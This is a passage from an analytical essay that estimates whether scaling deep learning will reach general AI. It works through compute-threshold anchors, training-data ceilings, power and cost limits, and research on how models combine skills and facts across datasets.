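They reply that their steps are general enough to cover any plausible route, and that they did adjust for earlier successes. For instance, they assume that a world on its way to this kind of AI will build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does. Some of their other adjustments lower the probability, because they think AI this powerful would make war and strict regulation more likely.

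This is a fair answer in principle, but it is hard to be confident that anyone can make such estimates well. Estimating the tenth step means imagining a world in which nine uncertain things have already happened. Modest errors in the same direction also compound quickly. Raising just the five lowest estimates by half would take the overall probability from 0.4% to 3%. The split between scaling and new ideas avoids most of this problem because it needs only three numbers and adds the probabilities of two routes to general AI, which doesn't push the answer down.

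### Asking how much

A yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish a system that just misses general AI from one that is nowhere near it. Someone who expects scaling to supply nine-tenths of human abilities and someone who expects it to supply half would both answer no, though the first should expect a much smaller gap for a new idea to fill. It therefore helps to ask separately what share of human abilities scaled-up systems will reach by a given date.

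*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to measure this. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities, each worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each ability's points are divided among narrower skills. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth two points each.

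| Ability, out of 10 | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total, out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

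The method specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of test questions. Anyone can check by hand whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also means two testers could give the same model different scores.

The equal weights are the most questionable part. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to prioritize breadth, which is reasonable, but no evidence shows that the ten abilities matter equally. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90, yet it would forget each day's work and so be unable to do most jobs. If storing memories counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 44. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging itself, because it lets a high score in one ability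 make up for a zero in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 zero, which seems too harsh for a system that can do so much.

Because each ability is capped and GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, a later model that proves a famous conjecture would get no more credit than one that can do calculus. The score also can't show whether an AI system could do a particular job. Hendrycks and colleagues say it measures human-level cognition, not specialised economic skills, and doesn't directly predict automation.

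For the same reasons, extending the trend is risky. The score rose by 30 points in about two years, and at that pace the remaining 43 would take about three more. But ten of those 43 points are for storing memories, where there was no progress between the two models. A forecast for each ability would be more useful than one for the total. The score for storing memories should stay low even after much more scaling if continual learning needs a new idea, but rise if longer contexts and written notes are enough.

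Grace and colleagues had tried a simpler version of the question. They asked researchers how far their own area had moved towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then projected each person's rate of progress forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. That is fairly close to the 24 years researchers gave for machines able to do every task, and far from the 93 they gave for every occupation. This suggests the estimate for tasks was closer to what they believed about their own fields.

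### A model question

It is easy to leave a question's most important word undefined. *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall* is a small prediction market that has stood at 21%. Its title refers to a wall between 2023 and 2025, but its author plans to settle it by checking for significant progress between the best models of 2025 and 2026. A slowdown in 2026 alone could therefore count as an earlier wall. The author will also decide afterwards what "significant" means, so traders are partly betting on the author's judgement.

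Concrete tests can go wrong too, if they measure something other than general intelligence. According to The Decoder, the stricter definition of AGI on Metaculus requires a system to withstand a questioner who is trying to expose it as a machine, and to have robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions. An AI that could do all the world's office work might fail this test because it couldn't assemble a car.

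A better question needs an outcome for every possible future, including one without general AI, and should let people calculate answers for more than one reading. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to general AI by 2040 through scaling alone on the broad reading, 25% to deep learning with a major new idea, 5% to something other than deep learning, and 40% to no general AI by then. If general AI arrives by 2040, the forecaster's probability that it came from scaling alone is 30/60, or 50%, the same as Hassabis's estimate in 2025. On the widest reading, which includes all deep learning, it is 55/60, or 92%, close to the Metaculus median. These probabilities are about which route comes first, not whether a new idea is necessary.

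The phrase "almost all" also needs a number. With a random sample of 200 tasks and a pass mark of 190, a system that can do 90% of all tasks has about a 1% chance of passing by luck, and one that can do 97% has about a 96% chance. In the wording below, the threshold for new ideas is a tenfold reduction in compute. That number is arbitrary, but stating it lets people argue about it before they make their forecasts.

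*How will developers have built the first general AI, if one exists by 31 December 2040? Give a probability for each of these outcomes, adding up to 100%:*

- *A: scaling alone, on the broad reading.*
- *B: deep learning with at least one new idea as important as the transformer.*
- *C: a system that does not rely mainly on deep learning.*
- *D: no general AI exists by that date.*

1. *Definition. General AI is a single AI system that at least matches people at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The judges draw 200 tasks at random from an official catalogue of occupations, leaving out manual work and giving each task a chance in proportion to the wages people earned for it in 2025. The system gets the same instructions, tools and time to learn as a new employee. It passes if experts who do not know who did the work rate it at least as good as a typical qualified worker's on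 190 tasks or more. It does not have to be cheap or on sale.*
2. *Existing methods. Transformers, pretraining by prediction, reinforcement learning, inference compute, written notes, outside tools such as code interpreters, and groups of cooperating models all count as scaling alone. So do improvements to them, however many there are.*
3. *New ideas. An idea counts towards B if developers had not used it in a leading model by the end of 2026 and if it passes a comparison. The developer trains two smaller systems, one with the idea and one with the best existing substitute. The idea passes if the substitute needs at least ten times as much compute to do as well, or cannot do as well at any size tried. The judges test each idea separately, and it makes no difference whether a person or an AI system thought of it.*
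4. *Borderline cases. An architecture like LeCun's, a learner like Sutton's that replaces pretraining, or explicit symbols inside the network can count towards B if it passes the comparison. Retraining a model regularly on its recent work counts towards A. If neural networks play only a minor part in the system, the answer is C.*
5. *Judges. Forecasters who favour A choose two judges, forecasters who favour B or C choose two, and those four choose a fifth. None of them may work for an AI developer or own shares in one. They decide by majority within 18 months of the closing date and publish their reasons. If the developer will not share enough evidence to choose between A, B and C, the judges cancel that part of the question and record only that general AI exists.*

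## Estimating the probability from training compute and data supply

A forecaster who gives scaling a 20% or an 80% chance of being enough needs some way to arrive at that number. One way is to compare two quantities. The first is the compute threshold, the unknown amount of training compute at which present methods would yield general AI. The second is the largest training run that developers can build and supply with data. Scaling is enough if the threshold is the smaller of the two:

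P(scaling is enough) = P(threshold ≤ largest feasible run)

Forecasters spread probability over the amounts of training compute that general intelligence might require, then add up the probability that lies below the largest feasible training run. The plausible amounts span many orders of magnitude, so forecasters usually work with exponents, treating the step from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP as equal to the step from 10²⁸ to 10²⁹.

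### Thresholds from biology

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known early estimate in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra asked how much computation it might take to produce something similar. Cotra estimated this in several ways and gave each a weight.

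| Anchor | What it counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks that last seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks that last up to about two weeks | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks that last up to many years | 15% |
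| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation in the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors | 10% |
| None of these | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. The neural network anchors are much higher because networks need far more examples than people do. They also depend heavily on the horizon, which is how long the network acts before it receives feedback on its performance. An example that lasts a day takes 86,400 times as much compute as one that lasts a second.

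The evolution anchor works best as an upper limit on the compute needed for general intelligence. In the 2024 interview with Filan, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI recalled it as about 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or up to 10⁴³ if our own evolution was unusually lucky. Anyone with that much compute could in principle rerun evolution, and he thought present techniques could probably do better than evolution.

Training runs have since passed only the lowest anchor. GPT-4 used about 20 times the face value of the lifetime anchor, and it was not general AI. Most of Cotra's probability lay above 10³⁰ FLOP, which no run has come near. Cotra's dates have been less accurate than the compute thresholds. Cotra's median for transformative AI was around 2050, revised to about 2040 in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The biggest known error was underestimating how fast developers would approach the threshold. Cotra's figures implied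 that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more calculation, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it has grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, a difference of more than 200-fold over five years.

### Thresholds from loss

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, starts from a model's loss instead of the brain. Imagine a perfect judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token adds a little evidence, and the average amount is the gap between the model's loss L and the floor E, the loss of a perfect predictor. Starting from even odds, the judge reaches 90% confidence when the odds are nine to one, which takes about this many tokens:

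tokens needed = ln 9 / (L − E)

With the 2022 scaling constants, Chinchilla's gap is 0.25, so a perfect judge could distinguish its text from human text after about nine tokens. For a model's text to pass as human for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, the gap would have to fall to 0.00022. Each hundredfold increase in compute only halves the gap, so this would take around 10⁴⁴ FLOP, more than the evolution anchor.

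A real reader needs much more text than a perfect judge, so the method includes a correction for the difference. If the reader needs 50 times as much, the gap only has to fall to 0.011, and the required compute drops to about 5 × 10³² FLOP. The estimate therefore depends heavily on this correction, which is hard to measure. Filan summarised the published range as 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP for AI about as smart as people.

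Sevilla described this as an upper bound, because imitating a scientist perfectly is much harder than writing something useful. Later events support that interpretation. NDTV reported that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in 2026, and Fortnow described how an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis the same year. The largest known training run had used only about a thousandth of the compute at the range's lower end. These results show that the method is a poor guide to when a particular ability will appear, but they don't show where the threshold for general AI is.

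Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on compute now centre on the 2030s. They also say that the models behind these forecasts should be tested adversarially, as climate models are, and that hardly anyone has done this.

### Sevilla's distribution

Sevilla's own estimate was much less precise. He thought the threshold for AI that could work alongside people in the economy was probably not 10²⁶ FLOP, because models had almost reached it, and probably not 10⁴⁰, which seemed too high. He settled on a roughly uniform distribution over the exponents from 26 to 36. He also thought that using more than 10³⁶ FLOP a year, the top of that range, might produce enough heat to melt the Earth.

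For the largest feasible run, he and Filan used the supply of text. They took the public web to hold about 400 trillion tokens. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 20 trillion parameters, and the usual rule for training compute gives:

6 × (2 × 10¹³) × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is the data ceiling, the largest training run that the available data can usefully support. Its exponent is 28.7, which is 2.7 above the bottom of a range of ten, so 27% of Sevilla's distribution lies below it. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

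| Case | Calculation | Probability below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Sevilla's range, ceiling of 5 × 10²⁸ | 2.7 / 10 | 27% |
| Ceiling ten times higher | 3.7 / 10 | 37% |
| Range extended to 10⁴⁰ | 2.7 / 14 | 19% |
| Runs reach an exponent of 27.5 without general AI | 1.2 / 8.5 | 14% |

Filan suggested the wider range and pointed out that most of it lies above the ceiling. But the distribution reflects ignorance. Sevilla warned against taking such numbers very seriously, and nothing in the evidence makes 10³⁶ a better end point than 10³³. Ending the range at 10³³ would raise the 27% to 39%.

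The last row of the table uses only one fact about the new model, which is that a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP failed to produce general AI. It removes every threshold up to that size and spreads the probability evenly over the rest. If the model could do nine-tenths of office jobs, a threshold just above 3 × 10²⁷ would look much more likely than one at 10³⁵, and the probability should rise. If the model were barely better than its predecessor, the probability should fall below 14%.

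### The largest runs so far

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now has the largest known training run. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate of almost 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 50 million times what GPT-1 needed in 2018. xAI's Grok 4 probably held the previous record, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

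OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. One method multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, the speed of each chip, and the fraction of that speed the run achieves. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run lasted 90 to 120 days and cost an estimated $500 million to $1 billion. The Blackwell chips OpenAI used can each do about 5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 of them would do about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 105 days. That is nearly twice the published estimate, but it would change the final probability by only about three percentage points, because a factor of two is small relative to such a wide range.

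This calculation would be unnecessary if a model had already passed the threshold. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believes the company has reached AGI and that Astra might be the model that did it. Epoch AI's tests give a reason to doubt this. According to its *Our latest work*, in November 2026 its researchers gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from their own jobs, and none of the models met the standard the researchers would expect of an employee.

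If Astra isn't general AI, Sevilla's range now starts at about 10²⁷. With the old data ceiling, the probability is 1.7 / 9, or 19%.

### How much data is left

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the public web holds about 300 trillion usable tokens, and that developers would be training on all of them by about 2028. Sevilla gave 500 trillion for all the indexed web, of which Common Crawl, a free archive that many developers use, is about a fifth. These differences matter more than they seem to, because the ceiling depends on the square of the supply. With D tokens of data and r tokens per parameter:

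data ceiling = 6D² / r

More data supports a larger model as well as longer training, so doubling the data supply quadruples the compute ceiling. With 300 trillion tokens instead of 400 trillion, the ceiling is 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Nesov's forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), which projects future training runs, uses less favourable numbers. Nesov assumes 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text, and many more tokens per parameter. He takes 40 tokens per parameter as the best ratio for an ordinary network at the scale of Meta's Llama 3. Today's large models are often sparse and use only some of their parameters for each token. Citing experiments from January 2025, Nesov multiplies the ratio by three for a network that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time, and by six for one that uses a thirtieth.

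At 120 tokens per parameter, a single pass through 200 trillion tokens supports a training run of only 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice Astra's and 25 times smaller than Sevilla's ceiling of 5 × 10²⁸. But the same experiments found that the first kind of sparse network gets about three times as much out of each unit of compute, which reduces the gap to a factor of about eight. On these assumptions, developers still reach the limit of fresh data with the models of 2027.

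Nobody outside the companies knows how much data they have. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that the companies could hold large amounts of images, video and code from their users. The commenter also noted that a million tokens of code lower the loss much less than a million tokens of ordinary language, so even an exact count of tokens would leave the ceiling uncertain.

### Raising the data ceiling

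The simplest way to get more out of a fixed supply of text is to train on it several times. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text, but that further passes soon helped much less. Nesov makes up half of any shortage of data (on a logarithmic scale) with extra passes and the other half by making the model larger than would otherwise be best, which he says a May 2026 paper loosely supports. This gives the following projections:

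| Model year | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens wanted | Shortage | Passes through the data | Parameters in use at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 160 trillion | None | 1 | 1.3 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 350 trillion | 1.75 times | 1.3 | 3.8 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 900 trillion | 4.5 times | 2.1 | 7.9 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3,000 trillion | 15 times | 3.9 | 48 trillion |

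Repeating data can therefore keep very large training runs going until about 2031, but the model will learn less from each unit of compute. According to an estimate in a comment under the post, the 2028 model would have about 20 times the effective compute of the 2026 model, compared with 30 times if there were enough data.

Better training methods may also get more out of the available data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens and asked how well they could do with no limit on compute. By penalizing large parameter values more strongly and combining the predictions of several models, they matched what ordinary training would achieve with about five times as much data. A fivefold increase in usable data would raise the ceiling 25-fold. But 200 million tokens is a millionth of what Nesov assumes developers have, and the method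 might not work as well at that scale.

Sevilla estimated that adding images and video would roughly triple the supply of data, which raises the ceiling about ninefold and increases the 27% in the original calculation to nearly 37%. That would allow perhaps two more years of growth. LeCun expects far more from video, but he counts raw bytes, whereas Sevilla estimated how much training the data could support.

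Synthetic data, which models produce themselves, could in principle remove the limit on training data. In 2024 OpenAI's models were writing about 100 billion tokens a day for users. At that rate they would write as much as the whole indexed web in a little over ten years. The main difficulty is quality, because models that train on unfiltered model output can get steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. Synthetic data works better where a program can check it, as in mathematics and coding, since developers can keep only the correct solutions. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, learned from synthetic examples to solve Olympiad geometry problems.

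For ordinary text, the best evidence comes from Kang and colleagues, who trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Training only on web text that a model had rephrased was no faster than training on the original web text. A mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when there was plenty of data. Synthetic text written in the style of textbooks did notably worse when used alone. These results suggest that synthetic data can make human text go further, but they are only weak evidence that models could keep improving once human text runs out.

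These limits all concern pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and graders more than text. The data ceiling is therefore a serious problem for scaling on the strict reading. On the broad reading, developers can put extra compute into reinforcement learning, where the supply of good tasks becomes the limit. No one has a comparable estimate of that supply.

### Power, chips, time and money

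Even with unlimited data, developers would still have to build and run the computers. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) reports that the energy needed to train the largest models is doubling every year, and that researchers expect training one such model by 2030 to take an amount of energy comparable to what New York consumes now. Compute grows faster than energy use because chips are becoming more efficient.

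The next step looks manageable. PC Gamer's article *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online, four times as many as Astra used. Infobae puts their power demand at about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling. A training run on all of them, with the same length and efficiency as Astra's, would reach about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A run at Sevilla's data ceiling would need much more power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem* calculates that ten gigawatts could supply about 3.7 million chips, enough for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. It proposes spreading the chips over several sites because no single site is likely to have that much power. Nesov expects a leading company to have about ten gigawatts by the end of 2027, but to use only about three to pretrain its 2028 model, because it also has to serve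 customers and run experiments.

The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, their share of the world's chips must rise by about 50% a year. That is possible for a while because Anthropic and OpenAI still use a minority of the total. But according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, within a few years the two companies' growth may depend on how fast the whole industry can expand, and the industry already invests close to $1 trillion a year.

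If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run would go from 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about two and a half years, or by early 2029. At 3.3-fold growth it would take until the end of 2029, less than a year longer, so a modest slowdown wouldn't change much at this scale. A slowdown matters more at larger scales. Reaching 10³⁶ FLOP would take 13 years even at fivefold growth, and there is no realistic way to keep that pace for so long.

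Developers can't make up the difference with longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish first. Extending Astra's run from three or four months to nine would at most triple its compute. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the nine-month limit around 2027.

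Money sets a softer limit. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* examines a US government project spending the same share of the economy as the Apollo programme did at its peak, about $244 billion a year. After three years, the project could do a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Private companies' spending is not so far from that level. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing, about four times its rate a year earlier. According to one study in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Another projects that, by the end of 2026, the largest cloud companies will be investing more than the cash they bring in. Both can be true for a time, since the companies can borrow.

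The next table applies these limits to Sevilla's distribution, with its lower end moved up to 10²⁷.

| Largest feasible run (FLOP) | What sets the limit | Probability that the threshold is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁷ | One pass through 200 trillion tokens | 3% |
| 2 × 10²⁸ | Nesov's projection for 2028, with two passes | 14% |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | Sevilla's data ceiling, or ten gigawatts for 100 days | 19% |
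| 1.2 × 10²⁹ | Three years of Apollo-scale spending | 23% |
| 2.2 × 10²⁹ | Nesov's projection for 2031, with four passes | 26% |
| 5 × 10²⁹ | Sevilla's data ceiling, raised tenfold | 30% |

Apart from the first row, the probabilities are fairly close together, although the training runs differ 25-fold in size. The limits on data, power and money affect the result less than the shape of the distribution does, and much less is known about that shape. Better algorithms would also lower the threshold, and a method that needs a tenth of the compute helps as much as a run ten times larger.

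A company may also choose not to make a training run that is feasible. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because scaling up post-training would have delayed the release.

### Does running out of data mean a new idea is needed?

Given the low probability below the ceiling, Filan argued that general AI needs at least one more big idea if developers run out of data before they reach it. Sevilla partly agreed, but he wasn't sure how big the idea would have to be, because it might be "use synthetic data", and that might simply work.

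Filan's argument is sound if the ceiling is fixed, because the same method could then never reach a threshold above it, however much compute it used. But estimates of the ceiling have changed each time someone has examined it closely, and most ways to raise it, such as training on the same text four times, are ordinary engineering rather than ideas on the level of the transformer. Synthetic data is already in wide use, so under the model question in the previous section, general AI that relied on it would count as scaling alone.

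Sevilla's reply also has a weakness, because an incentive to find more data doesn't guarantee that people will find it. He expects them to because the incentive will be huge, and he said that companies had so far managed with datasets that engineers put together in their spare time. If models turn out to learn little from synthetic text that wasn't already in the human text, they may need a way to learn much more from each example, as Sutskever thinks, and data would be short because they lack one.

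### If there is no threshold

The calculation so far assumes that some amount of compute would be enough to reach general intelligence. LeCun, Marcus and Sutton deny this for the methods they criticise. If they are right, neither a larger training run nor a better estimate of the data supply would make a difference, and even the 3% in the table is too high.

The remedy is to give their view a probability of its own. If q is the chance that no threshold exists, then:

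P(scaling is enough) = (1 − q) × P(threshold ≤ largest feasible run, if a threshold exists)

If q is 30%, Sevilla's original 27% falls to 19%, close to the sceptic's 20% in the previous section's example. If q is 70%, it falls to 8%. A forecaster can also include in q the possibility that the threshold is too high for anyone ever to reach, because in practice that is the same as having no threshold.

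Each large run that falls short should also raise q, by Bayes' rule. If F is the share of the distribution that the run has ruled out, the new value is q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − F)). The table starts from Sevilla's original range and ceiling.

| | q starts at 0% | q starts at 30% | q starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough, at the start | 27% | 19% | 8% |
| Scaling is enough, after runs reach 10²⁷ without general AI | 19% | 13% | 5% |
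| No threshold exists, after runs reach 10²⁷ without general AI | 0% | 32% | 72% |
| No threshold exists, after runs reach 5 × 10²⁸ without general AI | 0% | 37% | 76% |

If developers used all the available data and still didn't reach general AI, someone who had given the sceptics a 30% chance of being right should raise it only to 37%. Most of Sevilla's distribution for the threshold lies above the ceiling set by the data supply, so even someone who believes in a threshold would expect that run to fall short. The failure would be strong evidence that scaling won't reach general AI in practice, but weak evidence for the sceptics' explanation. No evidence can change a starting probability of 0%, which is a good reason to start higher.

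## Whether combining datasets lets models solve larger problems

Estimates of the data ceiling count tokens, but what a model learns from them also depends on how well it can use one source together with another. Pooling many datasets could help in three ways:

- Coverage means that the model can do more tasks. After training on chess games and contracts, it can handle both.
- Transfer means that data from one task makes the model better at another, as when French text improves its German.
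- Composition means that the model solves a problem that needs skills from several datasets and appears in none of them. Deciding whether a company may export a new encryption method, for example, takes both cryptography and law.

Whether models can combine skills matters most to the forecast because there are too many combinations to record. A thousand skills give about 4 × 10¹⁰ combinations of four, 8 × 10¹² of five and 1.4 × 10¹⁵ of six. If 400 trillion tokens of web text covered them evenly, each combination of four would get about 10,000 tokens, each of five about 50, and each of six less than one. Real text is very uneven, so many combinations of four are probably missing too. Models that can combine skills could do many tasks that aren't in their data, but if models can do little beyond the tasks in their data, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspected, scaling will run out of recorded tasks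 well before general AI.

### Coverage and transfer

Robotics is a good test of transfer between datasets, because each laboratory's dataset is small and usually comes from one kind of robot. For *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recorded attempts at tasks by 22 kinds of robot. They trained two models, RT-1-X (35 million parameters) and RT-2-X (55 billion), on data from nine robot arms. RT-2-X had already learned from images and text on the web. Both models take camera images and a written instruction, and output a movement of the robot's gripper.

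RT-1-X, a small model trained on pooled data, beat the laboratory's own model in four of five laboratories with small datasets, and its average success rate was 50% higher. Where a laboratory already had plenty of data, RT-1-X did worse than RT-1, the same network trained on that laboratory's data alone.

| Test | RT-1, one dataset | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen-type robot data (Bridge), tested at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
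| The same data, tested at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Six skills on Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

The small network seems to have lacked the capacity to learn all the datasets well. The larger model mostly avoided this problem, which suggests that pooling datasets helps more as models grow. But RT-2-X also benefited greatly from its web training. A version with 5 billion parameters had a 0% success rate on skills new to the robot when it was trained from scratch, and 48.7% when it started from a model trained on the web.

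The new skills appeared in the Bridge data, which came from a different robot, but not in the data from Google's robot. On these skills, a 55-billion-parameter model trained only on the Google robot's data succeeded 27.3% of the time, while RT-2-X succeeded 75.8% of the time. Without the Bridge data, RT-2-X fell to 42.8%, so that one dataset accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. The model combined one robot's body with another robot's skills, which is a modest kind of composition. Pooling did not improve success with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds (62% without it, 61% with it), and O'Neill's team could not say in general when transfer will happen.

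A later robot experiment suggests that variety itself helps. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned commands built from verbs, adjectives and nouns. It practised a third of the possible combinations and then attempted the rest. It succeeded on 85.1% of the unseen commands when the vocabulary had six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, but on only 29% when it had four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns. The robot also practised fewer commands with the smaller vocabulary, about 16 instead of 60, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

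Models transfer understanding between languages well but reasoning less well, so a model that reasons well in English and can write Thai can still be much worse at reasoning in Thai. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. When the models could reason in English, they did as well on questions in Chinese or French as on English ones, and the larger models came within about 10% on languages such as Thai and Latvian. When they had to reason in the language of the question, accuracy at 32 billion parameters fell by 28.8% on average.

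### A theory of combined skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a mathematical argument that composition should improve with scale. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Understanding a piece of text takes a fixed number of skills, which come at random from a long list.
2. Multiple-choice questions can test that understanding, and a model's errors on them closely follow the gap between its loss and the floor.
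3. The gap shrinks as the scaling law predicts.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. Because the skills are mixed at random, the mistakes can't fall heavily on most skills at once, and a theorem about random networks limits how uneven they can be. If we join the texts in pairs, at most 20% of the joined texts contain a mistake, and each can serve as a test of pairs of skills. If a larger model makes mistakes on half as many texts, at most 10% of the joined texts contain one. The larger model is then guaranteed to be as good at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills.

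Halving the gap takes about 100 times the compute, and another hundredfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four. Sevilla's data ceiling of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is about 50 times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, so on this theory the remaining data would support slightly less than one more doubling. But the theory gives only a lower bound, so real models may do better.

The first assumption is the weak point. Writers often combine cooking with chemistry but hardly ever with tax law. Arora and Goyal measure competence on the same kind of text that the model trained on, and they note that their definition doesn't cover other kinds. Their result explains how a model could handle many combinations that weren't in its training data, provided they resemble ones that were, but not how a network combines skills or whether it could join two fields that nobody has written about together.

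Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned the idea into a test. It randomly picks a few of 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and one of 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. It then asks a model for two or three sentences about the topic that show all the chosen skills. This is hard for people too, and the researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to combine four skills.

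Most models in 2023 struggled to combine three skills, but GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues used how often each skill and topic appears in ordinary text to estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills used a combination absent from its training data. This is good evidence that a model can do more than repeat combinations it has seen. But rhetorical skills are easy to put in one sentence, and combining cryptography with law is harder because each has to be correct in light of the other.

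### Joining facts from separate documents

Experiments with facts allow much tighter control over what a model has seen. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers gave GPT-3.5 further training on the distances between known cities and five places with meaningless names. One of these, "City 50337", was Paris, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. After about 5,000 examples for each place, the model could often name the country City 50337 is in and the food people eat there without writing out any reasoning, although no single document contained the answer. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task given to both, but results were unreliable when the hidden pattern was complicated.

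Joining just two facts can be harder. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could recall the individual facts and usually answered correctly if they could write out the steps. If they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even after training on 450 other couples with the answers supplied.

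The same models could combine two new facts that appeared in one document or in the prompt, and could combine a new fact with one learned earlier. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. The failure is therefore limited to combining new facts from separate documents, which is the case that matters for composition.

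The transformer's design partly explains this. Each token passes through the layers once, in order, so the network has to identify Hay in an early layer and look up Hay's birthplace in a later one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer from scratch to find where this process fails. The model answered new questions correctly if the second fact had appeared in other combinations during training, but failed if that fact had only appeared alone, because the upper layers had learned to produce the fact but not to work it out from an intermediate result. Running the same four layers twice largely fixed the problem.

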